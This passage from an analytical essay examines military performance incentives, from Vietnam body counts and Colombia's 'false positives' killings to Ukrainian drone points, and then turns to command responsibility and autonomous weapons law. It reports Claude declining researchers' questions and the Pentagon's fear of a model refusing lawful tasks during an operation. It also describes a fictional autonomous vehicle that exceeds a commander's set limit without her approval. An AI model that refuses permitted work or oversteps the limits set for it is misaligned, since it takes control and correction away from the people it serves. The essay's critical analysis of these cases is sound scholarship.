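Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested alternatives to a bonus. An employer can restrict the activities that compete with an unmeasured task, and they expected the tightest restrictions where performance is hardest to measure. It can also put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another, and pay a bonus only for the first. A military force could give the bonus to strike crews and keep reconnaissance crews on ordinary pay. But strike crews see a great deal through their own cameras, so some of the most useful intelligence would still depend on people who have a reason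 not to spend time on it.

Besides neglect, strong incentives can lead people to fake results. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) advised that it is typically best to avoid strong incentives, and gave the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. MacLeod describes a smaller case at Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer that paid secretaries by the keystroke, where one secretary spent her lunch break hitting the same key repeatedly.

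Before the bonus, keystrokes were probably quite a good proxy for useful typing, since a secretary who typed more letters hit more keys. The bonus gave people a reason to hit keys without typing anything useful. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in the context of monetary policy, observing that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Goodhart's law, as people now usually state it, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

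The number of hits by drone crews might fail as a measure in the same way. Units that hit many targets may also be the ones that cooperate best, so a staff that studied past records would find that hits predicted success. If the staff then rewarded hits, units could raise their scores by cooperating less.

### Body counts in Vietnam

The United States fought the Vietnam War largely by attrition. American commanders hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and its southern allies, the Viet Cong, could replace them. There was no steady front line whose movement would show who was winning, so the number of enemy dead became the main measure of success. (Ukraine's goal of 50,000 Russian losses a month relies on the same arithmetic.)

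After a fight, soldiers were supposed to search the ground and count the bodies. The company radioed its figure to the battalion, which passed it up through brigade and division to headquarters in Saigon. The rules let units count men of fighting age and anyone else known to have carried a weapon, so a dead farmer could easily be counted. Units often estimated because searching was dangerous, the enemy carried away many of its dead, and artillery and aircraft killed people whom no American soldier saw. Two units in the same battle could also report the same bodies. The officers' careers depended on the figures they reported.

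*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) collects accounts of the rewards for a high body count. Senior officers set production quotas and scored the units below them with systems of "debit" and "credit", and a high count was crucial for promotion. Soldiers in one unit got three days' leave for a confirmed kill and went to the beach at Vung Tau. Others got medals, extra beer or light duty at base camp. Officers' short command tours added to the pressure.

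Several kinds of evidence suggest that the counts were too high. According to the political scientist Guenter Lewy, Pentagon officials believed the totals should be cut by about 30 per cent. Lewy himself thought that perhaps a third of the reported enemy dead were civilians. When the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam, 61 per cent said the count was often inflated, and only 2 per cent considered it a valid measure of progress. The generals had reason to blame the system after losing the war, but they also knew it first-hand because they had run it.

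The US 9th Infantry Division reported killing nearly 11,000 enemy fighters in Operation Speedy Express, a campaign in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969. It captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 reported kills. Some guerrillas carried no weapon, and comrades recovered the weapons of others, but the Army's own inspector general later estimated that there had been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

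The national total is harder to dismiss. The Americans claimed about 950,000 enemy dead between 1965 and 1974, and in 1995 Vietnam's government announced that 1.1 million communist fighters had died between 1954 and 1975. The two figures cover different periods and causes of death, so one can't be used to confirm the other, and deaths that nobody saw may have offset false reports. But even if the American total was roughly right, the strategy failed, because North Vietnam kept replacing its dead and won. More honest counting would have spared some civilians, but enemy deaths would still have been the wrong measure of progress.

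### Colombia's false positives

Between 2002 and 2008 Colombian soldiers murdered thousands of civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these killings "false positives". In 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the tribunal set up under Colombia's 2016 peace agreement, put the number of victims at no fewer than 6,402. Soldiers abducted people or lured them to remote places, shot them and put weapons beside the bodies. They typically chose people on the margins of society, such as petty criminals, the homeless and the mentally ill.

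Álvaro Uribe won the presidency in 2002 on a promise to defeat the guerrillas, and the armed forces soon began to reward results more heavily. Soldiers earned time off, medals, training courses and promotion for combat killings. A sergeant involved in the killings won a trip to the United States for a course on human rights. One soldier told a United Nations investigator that his unit got 15 days off for a killing, and that soldiers tried to "earn" time off as important holidays approached.

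A secret army directive of November 2005 added a table of payments for killing or capturing guerrillas and seizing weapons. The payments were meant for outside informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some collected them. The directive capped the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders but not for ordinary fighters. A superior didn't have to authorise the operation beforehand, and a unit could justify a killing with intelligence it produced afterwards, which made it easier to murder a stranger and collect the reward.

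The Colombian army's growth put more ambitious officers in charge. The military grew from about 160,000 soldiers in 2002 to 430,000 by the end of the decade and ran short of generals, so colonels took over many brigades. Promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in an officer's career there, and it depended partly on results.

Acemoglu and colleagues extended Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to explain what happened. An officer can put effort into fighting guerrillas or into faking their deaths. If we leave out accidental deaths and any effect of one kind of effort on the cost of the other, the officer will choose

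real effort = r/c, and fake effort = pr/f

Here r is the strength of the reward, including how much the officer cares about promotion. The values c and f measure how burdensome real and fake effort are for the officer, and p measures how easily a fake passes as genuine, from 0 to 1. Suppose r = 1, c = 2, f = 1 and p = 0.5. The officer puts in 0.5 units of real effort and 0.5 units of fake effort. If the army doubles the reward, both rise to 1, so there is more real fighting and more murder. If the reward stays at 1 and stronger courts cut p to 0.1, fake effort falls to 0.1 and real effort stays at 0.5.

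The model therefore predicts more false positives under colonels, who have a higher r, and where weak courts raise p. Acemoglu and colleagues tested both predictions with data from 893 municipalities for 2000 to 2010. A Jesuit research organisation supplied records of the killings, which it drew from the press, clergy and other local sources. The researchers worked out the rank of each brigade's commander partly from old versions of the army's website. They measured the weakness of local courts by the share of complaints against public officials from 1995 to 1999 that concerned the judiciary.

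| Average per municipality per year | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents of false positives | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Incidents in which the state killed real rebels | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.058 |

False positives became 13 times as common during the years of strong rewards. They rose more where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades and where courts were weaker. If the extra deaths had been accidents in a fiercer war, killings of real rebels should also have risen more where courts were weaker, but the researchers found no such increase.

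The effects of rank and courts are fairly small, however. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that putting generals in charge everywhere would have prevented about 7 per cent of the incidents, and that giving every municipality the lowest level of judicial complaints would have prevented about 10 per cent. The result for colonels is also less robust than the result for courts. It shrinks by 30 to 50 per cent when the researchers allow each municipality its own trend, and in some versions it is no longer statistically significant. The researchers say none of these estimates establishes a cause.

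The rewards applied across the whole country, so comparing municipalities can't show how many people would have died without them. The evidence for their effect is mainly the timing and the testimony. The army became less than three times as large but committed 13 times as many murders, so its growth alone doesn't explain the increase. The killings also fell sharply after 2008, even though colonels commanded more brigades by then. But that year, after journalists reported that the army had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá, the government ended the rewards, dismissed senior officers and created a special unit of prosecutors. Fear of prison may therefore have reduced the killings as much as the loss of the bonus did.

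One brigade's experience suggests that much depended on the commander. Colonel Borja, who confessed to 57 false positives, said that his brigade commander, Colonel Peña, wanted to top the list of brigades by number of rebels killed. Peña set killing targets, and officers who missed their quota were moved out. When General Jorge Salgado took over the brigade, he investigated its reports and dismissed Borja. Reported killings fell from 181 a year to 60. Both commanders had full authority over the brigade and worked under the same national incentives.

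The rewards seem to have achieved little, even apart from the murders. Acemoglu and colleagues found no improvement in security in the municipalities with more colonels, where guerrillas and paramilitaries attacked as often as before. The local courts there got worse over the period. In the model, an officer who profits from fakes also profits from a court that can't detect them, which could explain the decline. There are also accounts of officers obstructing investigations.

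The economist Canice Prendergast, whom Acemoglu and colleagues quote, says that people should never be paid for performance when the same person "both diagnoses and cures the problem". The Colombian army broke this rule by letting soldiers decide who was a guerrilla and then rewarding them for killing him. Philippine police had the same power in the anti-drug campaign that Amnesty International investigated in 2017. An officer said that headquarters secretly paid his unit 8,000 to 15,000 pesos (about $160 to $300) for each person killed and nothing for an arrest.

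### When prize money worked

The Royal Navy rewarded combat for well over a century and usually won. From 1708, the Crown gave the crew of a British warship the whole value of any enemy ship and cargo they captured. Before 1808 the captain normally took three-eighths, or a quarter if he was under an admiral's orders, and the ordinary seamen shared a quarter. When two British ships captured the Spanish treasure ship *Hermione* in 1762, each captain received about £65,000 and each seaman about £485, roughly thirty years' pay for a seaman.

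This reward also encouraged crews to pursue merchant ships instead of enemy warships. A merchant ship might carry a fortune and surrender at the first shot, while a warship carried little cargo and fired back. Escorting a convoy earned no reward unless an enemy appeared. The government partly corrected the imbalance by paying "head money" of £5 for each man aboard an enemy warship, so that a crew would still earn something if the enemy ship sank.

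Allen (2002), in *The British Navy Rules*, argues that the Navy succeeded because it combined prize money with rules that made captains fight. He finds that better ships or training can't explain its record against the French. Under the Articles of War, a captain who held back could be executed, and in 1757 the Navy shot Admiral John Byng for failing to do his utmost. Fleets fought in a line, where an admiral could see which ships hung back. Lieutenants kept their own logs, which the Admiralty could compare with the captain's account.

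The Navy also had more captains than ships. Friedman explains in *History, Institutions and Economics* that a captain who seemed incompetent could end up ashore on half pay, with no chance of prize money, and that in peacetime a minor failing might be enough. The chance of a prize therefore gave captains a strong reason to obey even orders that earned them nothing. The Navy used constraints to protect the tasks it did not reward, which is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend.

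Farrell (2005), in *Rum, Sodomy and the Nash*, objects that Allen treats the Navy's rules as an efficient solution to a monitoring problem, a mistake he considers typical of economists who study institutions. An economist who looks for a hidden purpose in every odd rule will probably find one, but a rule can also survive because powerful people profit from it or because nobody gets round to changing it. Captains certainly profited from prize money. Allen's *'the Lesser of Two Weevils'* explains the Navy's food supply in a similar way, interpreting the Victualling Board's mutual surveillance and excessive punishments as ingenious responses to the difficulty of measuring what its people did.

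Britain also had advantages whose effects are hard to separate from those of its rules. In the later wars it had more ships than France, and British crews gained practice at sea while they blockaded French crews in harbour. Allen compares the Navy with privateers, private ships licensed to take prizes, which could earn prize money but weren't under naval discipline. They generally preferred merchant ships to warships. That is good evidence that prize money alone didn't make people fight, but it doesn't show how much prize money added to the effect of discipline.

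Prize money was much harder to fake than a body count. The crew had to bring the ship into port, where an admiralty court decided whether the capture was lawful before anyone was paid, and buyers set the ship's price. A captain who seized a neutral ship could owe damages. ePoints are somewhere between the two systems. Analysts outside the unit check the video, as the court checked the capture, but officials have to set the value of a destroyed tank because it isn't sold.

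### Rewards, duty and cohesion

A reward might also weaken the reasons people already have for doing a job, an effect psychologists and economists call crowding out. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), Israeli day-care centres fined parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, until the fine let them treat the extra time as something they had paid for.

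Soldiers who protect the infantry because they feel they owe it to them might similarly come to think of protection as unpaid work. The nearest military evidence is a study by Amy Wrzesniewski, Barry Schwartz and colleagues (2014), which followed more than 11,000 West Point cadets, some for over a decade. Cadets who came for reasons internal to the job, such as wanting to be an officer, were more likely to graduate and be commissioned. This advantage was smaller among those who also had strong instrumental motives, such as getting a better job later. The study compared people who arrived with different motives, so it can't show that paying a dedicated officer would make him less dedicated.

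Rewards can also make soldiers try too hard. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Philipp Ager, Leonardo Bursztyn and Hans-Joachim Voth (2016) on German fighter pilots in the Second World War. The German armed forces praised outstanding pilots by name in a daily bulletin. When a pilot was praised, his former squadron mates began to compete. The best of them shot down more aircraft, but the less skilled ones gained little and died at a higher rate. An army that publishes a ranking of units should likewise expect weak units to take risks to catch up.

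How a reward affects cohesion probably depends on who gets it. Sociologists who studied the armies of the Second World War found that soldiers fought largely for the small group around them, so a bonus that one soldier wins at another's expense could damage cohesion. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a related argument by the economist Edward Lazear, that employers should keep pay differences small where workers need to cooperate. A reward shared by the whole unit, like prize money or ePoints, avoids rivalry among its members and may even bring them closer together. Units then compete with each other instead, which Ukrainian soldiers have complained about.

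None of this research tested rewards for hits among soldiers already in combat, to whom staying alive and protecting friends may matter much more than points. It is therefore plausible but unproven that rewards destroy the sense of duty. There is much stronger evidence that they distort effort and encourage false reports.

### Would better sensors solve the problem?

An officer in Vietnam could make up ten enemy deaths because nobody checked. Today a drone often records the strike, and software can compare the footage with earlier images, look for two units claiming the same wreck and flag edited video. In the Colombian model, these checks lower p, the chance that a false claim is accepted, so they reduce false claims without weakening the reward for real effort.

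But a camera can verify only what is visible. The victims in Colombia really were dead, often with a weapon beside them, and soldiers lied about who they were. Investigators found boots on the wrong feet, guns that had not been fired, and a magazine inside a boot, where it would have been painful to walk on. Image-recognition software might detect some of these mistakes, but soldiers who knew what it looked for would stage the scene more carefully. Investigators would then need witnesses who could say that the dead man had never been a guerrilla. The software would also have to be outside the unit's control, because officers who had a reason to weaken the courts would have the same reason to ask for a more lenient verification threshold.

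Even with perfect verification, if the bonus pays only for hits, the drone unit with 10 hours to divide still spends them all on hits and none on sharing, and the force still gets 20 instead of 24. Verification could also make the loss worse. A ministry that trusts its figures may raise the bonus, and a unit that had kept sharing out of loyalty might then decide that the bonus was too large to give up.

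Software could also measure sharing, for example by crediting a unit whenever a neighbour's strike used its report. If the credit reflected the report's true value, the unit would choose the best split of its time between sharing and attacking targets. This would work for intelligence that leads to a hit, but not for a warning that persuades a neighbour to stay under cover, because that produces no event to count. Awarding points for the reports themselves would encourage copying. If each report earned 0.5 points and an hour on targets earned 2, a crew that could rewrite ten old reports in an hour would earn 5 points without telling its neighbours anything new.

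Software can detect copies, and the ministry can adjust the formula each time a crew finds a new trick. But someone must first notice that the score no longer reflects how the war is going, which requires another way of knowing how it is going. Writing in 2000, MacLeod thought people could judge performance better than any mechanical measure because they could recognise patterns. Software has since closed much of the gap with people in recognising images, but someone still has to decide what good performance would be in a situation nobody has described to the software.

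Better sensors may make rewards less necessary. Allen argues that the Navy needed its unusual incentives because the Admiralty couldn't tell whether a captain had avoided a battle or had simply lost the wind. Once ships had steam engines, captains could no longer blame the wind, and the Navy gradually replaced the old rewards with ordinary salaries and supervision. Similarly, a commander who can watch film of a crew's whole night, including the hour it spent warning its neighbours, has less reason to reward it for each hit.

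## Who answers when a rule or a reward caused the act

A commander who can watch footage of a crew's whole night may have a legal duty to act on what it shows. Under the law of war, courts can convict superiors over their subordinates' crimes, even if the superiors never ordered them.

The law also requires armies to have such superiors. The Hague Regulations of 1907 gave militias the rights of soldiers only if their commander was responsible for his subordinates. Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires every armed force to have a responsible command and a disciplinary system. Soldiers may kill enemy fighters without committing murder, but in return they must belong to a force that someone can restrain. The one in charge must be a person, because courts cannot imprison a program and the International Criminal Court (ICC) can try only human beings.

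A state owes compensation when its forces break the law, whether the cause was an order, a program or a bonus, so in that sense the state always answers. But the prospect of a payment from the treasury years later does little to restrain an officer who is about to approve a strike.

### Command responsibility

Articles 86 and 87 of Protocol I require commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by the people under them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, makes that failure a basis for criminal conviction. Once a subordinate has committed a crime, the court asks three things about the superior.

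The superior must have had effective control, which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined as the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. Rank alone doesn't prove this, and the tribunal held that even substantial influence over the culprits isn't enough. The superior must also have known about the crime or had reason to know. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders who didn't know can still be responsible if they should have known, but civilian superiors only if they consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crime. Finally, the superior must have failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the crime, punish it or report it to investigators. In 2018 the ICC's appeal judges acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of controlling troops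 in another country.

The United States has joined neither treaty, but in 1946 its Supreme Court let stand a death sentence against Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general who had failed to restrain his troops. Ukraine belongs to both, but when it joined the ICC, it declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals.

### The commander who approved the recommendation

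Suppose a brigade commander approves a strike on what the software has labelled a radar, and the missile hits an ambulance. The commander made the decision, so the first issue is his own conduct. Article 57 of Protocol I requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. He can't pass that duty to the software, and its recommendation is not a defence.

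He is not necessarily a war criminal. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so an honest mistake is not a crime under it, and a careless one usually isn't either. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for unlawful attacks on civilians, and national military law can also punish negligence. If an audit had warned the commander that three of the last ten objects the software identified as radars were something else, and he kept approving strikes without fresh imagery, he would face much greater legal risk.

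Command responsibility adds little here. The crew that fired the missile also believed it was attacking a radar, so it probably committed no crime for which its superior could be liable. The software made the mistake, but software can't commit a crime, and a court probably wouldn't treat it as a subordinate.

The law is least clear about how much checking is feasible. Courts ask what a reasonable military commander would have done with the information available. In Aghion and Tirole's model, however, a sensible superior often approves good advice without checking it. If a court accepted that as reasonable, the commander would be innocent, and everyone else who acted in good faith probably would be too.

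In an earlier chapter, also called *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt (2023) describes "cooked apples", sane soldiers who have lost awareness of the situation and the ability to act on it because the decision system gives them too small a role. She does not hold them morally responsible for the result, but she writes that a commander who gives in to automation bias has abdicated a duty. An officer's responsibility may depend on whether he could have demanded more time or better information.

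### The official who set the points

Now suppose that a civilian official sets a reward of 12 points for killing an enemy soldier. A drone crew kills a soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands, and uploads the film. Analysts confirm the death, and the unit gets its points. (This case is invented.)

| Element | Commander who approved the strike | Official who set the points |
|---|---|---|
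| A subordinate's crime | Probably none, because the crew made an honest mistake | The crew committed one, but it may not be the official's subordinate |
| Effective control | Yes, over the crew | Doubtful: the official can withhold points but can't give the crew orders |
| Knowledge | Depends on earlier warnings about the software | None before the first killing, but the film reaches the official's office afterwards |
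| Failure to act | Depends on whether there was time to check | Could have stopped the points and sent the film to prosecutors |

The crew is guilty, and the crew's commander is liable if he saw the film and did nothing. The official is harder to hold liable because influence isn't effective control, even though a reward may influence a crew more than a distant general does. An official who can also suspend units or start disciplinary proceedings might be liable.

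Prosecutors could instead charge the official with inducing the crime or helping with it. This would be easy if the table offered points for killing prisoners. The case would be much weaker if the table rewarded kills in general, because the official could say it was meant for lawful ones. That defence weakens if the office has received films of three unlawful killings and awarded points each time. Even then, the ICC requires a person who helps with a crime to act for the purpose of facilitating it, while the Yugoslav tribunal accepted knowledge as enough.

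This use of the law seems largely untested. Colombia's peace tribunal has charged officers over the "false positives" killings, but the senior ones had commanded the killers and done more than offer rewards. If an army moved from orders to rewards, the ministry could therefore shape what crews do while commanders face most of the criminal risk.

### Whether points can reward lawful conduct

The Hague Regulations forbid treacherous killing, which the US Army's 1956 manual on the law of war interpreted as a ban on putting a price on an enemy's head or offering a reward for him "dead or alive". The ban was aimed at bounties that invite anyone to hunt a person down. It is less clear that it covers rewards a state gives its own forces for attacks they could lawfully make anyway, such as the Royal Navy's head money.

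Two US Army lawyers, Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, argue in *Ready Soldier One* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, that a points system can make soldiers more law-abiding. Ukrainian units must film their attacks to earn points. The film helps to show whether the target was military and what precautions the crew took, and crews have a reason to be careful if they know investigators can use it later. Units also get their drones through official channels, where lawyers and security staff can vet the equipment. If only lawful attacks earn points, units get better weapons by obeying the law.

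Bird and Lukomski admit that they assume the last condition. They also concede that units might leave out questionable footage, that crews might attack on incomplete intelligence to get points, and that treating killing as a game could dull soldiers' sense of its gravity. They expect the shortage of munitions to discourage hasty strikes. Shortage may have that effect when the weapon is an expensive missile, but a crew has less reason to hold back when its drone is cheap and the strike might earn a replacement.

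Their strongest point is about the film. Points do give crews a reason to collect it, but an army could require film without rewarding kills. Points also give crews no reason to submit film of an attack that went wrong, which is the film an investigator most needs.

Suppose a crew finds a soldier lying beside a wrecked motorbike and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he is too badly wounded to fight. If he can still fight, killing him is lawful and earns 12 points. If he can't, reviewers will reject the claim but impose no penalty. Attacking earns an average of 8.4 points (0.7 × 12), and holding fire earns nothing. For the points to discourage the attack, the average penalty per attack must exceed 8.4 points. If reviewers detect every unlawful kill, the penalty for each must exceed 28 points (8.4 ÷ 0.3). If they detect one in five, it must exceed 140. If crews choose which films to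 upload, they could lower the detection rate further.

The calculation also shows that points fit this part of the law badly. Killing a soldier who is out of the fight is forbidden no matter how many points a crew gains or loses by it. A scheme that relied on penalties would encourage crews to weigh the points they would lose for a crime against what they might gain from it.

Rewarding restraint directly has its own problems. If a ministry gave points for attacks that crews call off, a crew could fly over a hospital and claim credit for not bombing it. Civilian deaths are also a poor basis for scoring, because the legal test is whether the harm a commander expected was excessive compared with the military advantage. A reckless attack that kills nobody by luck would score better than a careful one that kills a child whom nobody could have seen.

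Soldiers who surrender or are wounded are the hardest cases for a system that pays for kills, and Bird and Lukomski don't discuss them. Article 41 of Protocol I forbids attacking anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, or whose wounds leave him unable to defend himself, as long as he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. The second drone that collects proof may find such a soldier alive. If a death earns more than a wound, the drone's pilot has a reason to attack him again. A ministry could remove that reason by paying the same for a wound as for a death.

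The ministry could also award more points for prisoners. If an attempt to capture a soldier works one time in four and a kill earns 12 points, a prisoner would have to earn more than 48 for crews to gain more by attempting capture. But a drone can't search a man or lead him away, and the nearest infantry may be kilometres off. American doctrine protects a surrendering soldier only if accepting the surrender is feasible, and it is unclear what counts as feasible for a pilot who can see him only on a screen. The ministry would need to give crews a procedure for handling surrenders, and an officer would have to enforce it.

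### The rules now in force

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so a commander might exercise enough judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target in advance. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Hepworth and colleagues still cited the 2023 version in 2026, though the Pentagon may have amended it since.

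NATO's policy covers more kinds of software but is less specific. The alliance adopted principles for responsible military AI in 2021, including lawfulness, traceability and clear human responsibility, and updated its AI strategy in 2024. The principles apply to AI in general, including a program that ranks targets for an officer. But they are policy commitments and don't specify how long the officer should spend on the ranking.

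Countries have also discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference began in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an expert group had already agreed on what a set of rules might contain, but not on whether they should be binding.

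The conference left that undecided. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, and the instrument could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, wanted to start negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses a softer verb (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes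 the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding treaty.

Most countries want a treaty on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 in favour and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, but if the main producers of these weapons did not join, it would bind the states least likely to use them.

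| Rules | Autonomous weapons | Decision-support software | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law of war | Yes | Yes, through the attack that follows | Yes, through the attack that follows |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Only functions within a weapon system, such as pointing out targets | No |
| NATO's AI principles | Yes, if they use AI | Yes, if it uses AI | Only if AI runs them |
| UN talks | Yes | Not if a person selects the target | No |

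A points table is therefore outside all the specialised rules unless software runs it. A system that proposes a hundred targets to a hurried officer is mostly outside the rules on autonomous weapons, because the officer formally selects each target. A government could comply with all of these rules and still leave its commanders with little real authority.

### A supplier that set limits

In 2026 Anthropic tried to set its own limits on the Pentagon's use of its language model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. When the talks failed, Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and he formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws. It lets the government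 stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in work for the Pentagon.

The government argued that it couldn't depend on a tool that might refuse to work. Its evidence, as summarised in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described broader restrictions than the two named in other accounts. In remarks that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces, he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

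Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety and was using a law meant for hostile foreign actors. It told the court that other American companies could face the same treatment for refusing a Pentagon demand. Seventeen former national security officials wrote in support of Anthropic that no developer can keep a safety promise if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban.

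In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority ruled that the law behind it doesn't require malicious intent, while the dissenting judge thought it did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical analysis, notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The majority relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates.

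In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

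The Pentagon has a fair point that when a model refuses a lawful task in the middle of a battle, the company has in effect overruled an officer, and nobody at the company answers for the soldiers who may die. But a published contract term is easier to plan around than a hidden threshold in targeting software, because a commander knows about it beforehand and the ministry can buy from another company. Anthropic's two limits would do little to protect a commander's real authority. Neither limit concerns rewards, and Maven has used Claude to support decisions that people formally make, which isn't fully autonomous weaponry.

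### Deciding in advance

Because machines can act too fast for people, Devitt proposes that the commander decide beforehand what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. An advance control directive would set out these decisions. It is modeled on the advance care directives that patients sign to say what treatment they want if they can no longer choose.

A commander would first work through situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow the simulation down for a cyber-defence system that acts in milliseconds, and speed it up for an undersea vehicle that does nothing for weeks, so that people could follow each decision. The commander would then sign a directive covering the missions the system may carry out, the conditions it needs, the risks the commander accepts, and which failures are the manufacturer's responsibility. In the field,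 the system would compare what its sensors detect with the situations in the directive and keep a record for review. More senior commanders would have to understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for using the system.

This would help a court a great deal, because the signature identifies a person, the simulations show what that person knew, and the record shows whether the system stayed within its limits. A commander could also show that they received only part of the relevant information, and Devitt thinks this gap would reduce their moral responsibility.

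However, Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change in ways that earlier conversations didn't cover. War changes faster, and an enemy will look for situations the directive left out. MacLeod's objection to long contracts also applies, because nobody can simulate every situation. Recognising the situation is difficult too. In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor identifies a truck with 95 per cent confidence when the object is only cardboard wheels, so a directive could authorise an action that would be right only if the truck were real.

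Devitt wrote about machines, but a ministry could use the same method for a reward table (this extension is an inference). A named officer would sign the point values, list the situations in which they stop applying, and record who can suspend them. Before signing, the officer would ask crews in a simulation to earn as many points as possible and see what they neglected. This process wouldn't give the officer effective control over crews, but it would make it harder to claim later that nobody had chosen how many points an infantryman was worth.

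### Commanding a machine by intent

Hepworth and colleagues use "meaningful human command" for a different arrangement, in which a commander treats a machine much like a subordinate under mission command. They think the more familiar standard, meaningful human control, requires too much supervision. Under that standard, a person must usually understand what the system is doing and have time to step in. This requirement removes much of the benefit of autonomy and cannot be met when the enemy jams the radio.

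They explain their model through a fictional casualty evacuation. A soldier needs surgery and aircraft can't reach him, so the commander uses an unmanned ground vehicle. She tells it the purpose of the mission and her priorities. The vehicle proposes a fast exposed route, a partly covered one and a slow concealed one. She picks the partly covered route, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report any deviation that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. It repeats the mission back to her and sets off.

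When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down by itself, because this adds only 2 or 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle requests guidance, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, calculating that this serves her purpose. She approves the decision when contact returns, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

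Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, and a good human driver might well have done the same. But the commander set a limit, and the vehicle went past it before she could answer. In the story, the detour was safe. If the vehicle had driven into a minefield, her approval would have come too late, and a court would have to decide whether her intent authorised the detour or her limit forbade it. A clearer order would include instructions for what the vehicle should do if nobody replies. The stakes would be higher for an armed vehicle whose limit concerned which buildings it could attack.

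The model also depends on machines understanding intent, and Hepworth and colleagues are cautious about this. They adopt an assessment in which mutual trust doesn't apply to machines, while shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative apply only in some contexts. A machine can't trust its commander, even if she has confidence in it because it has passed its tests. Soldiers may also misread a machine's behaviour. In another example from the paper, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function has made it favour a familiar beacon, but the platoon treats it like a loyal dog.

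They reject the idea that autonomous systems create a gap in accountability, because people always make a chain of decisions before a machine acts. They would spread controls across the whole human and machine team and secure accountability at the level of the military unit. The chain exists, but criminal courts have to find one person in it who had control, knew enough and failed to act. Control and knowledge may be split between a designer who didn't know about the battle and a commander who had no control over the design.

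## Who would push for the change and who would resist it

A government may accept unclear responsibility for what its machines do if it believes it would otherwise lose a war. Governments that believe this are usually worried about speed. If one side's software can detect a target, choose a weapon and fire within seconds while the other side waits for an officer's approval, the slower side will keep attacking targets that have already moved.

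### The argument from speed

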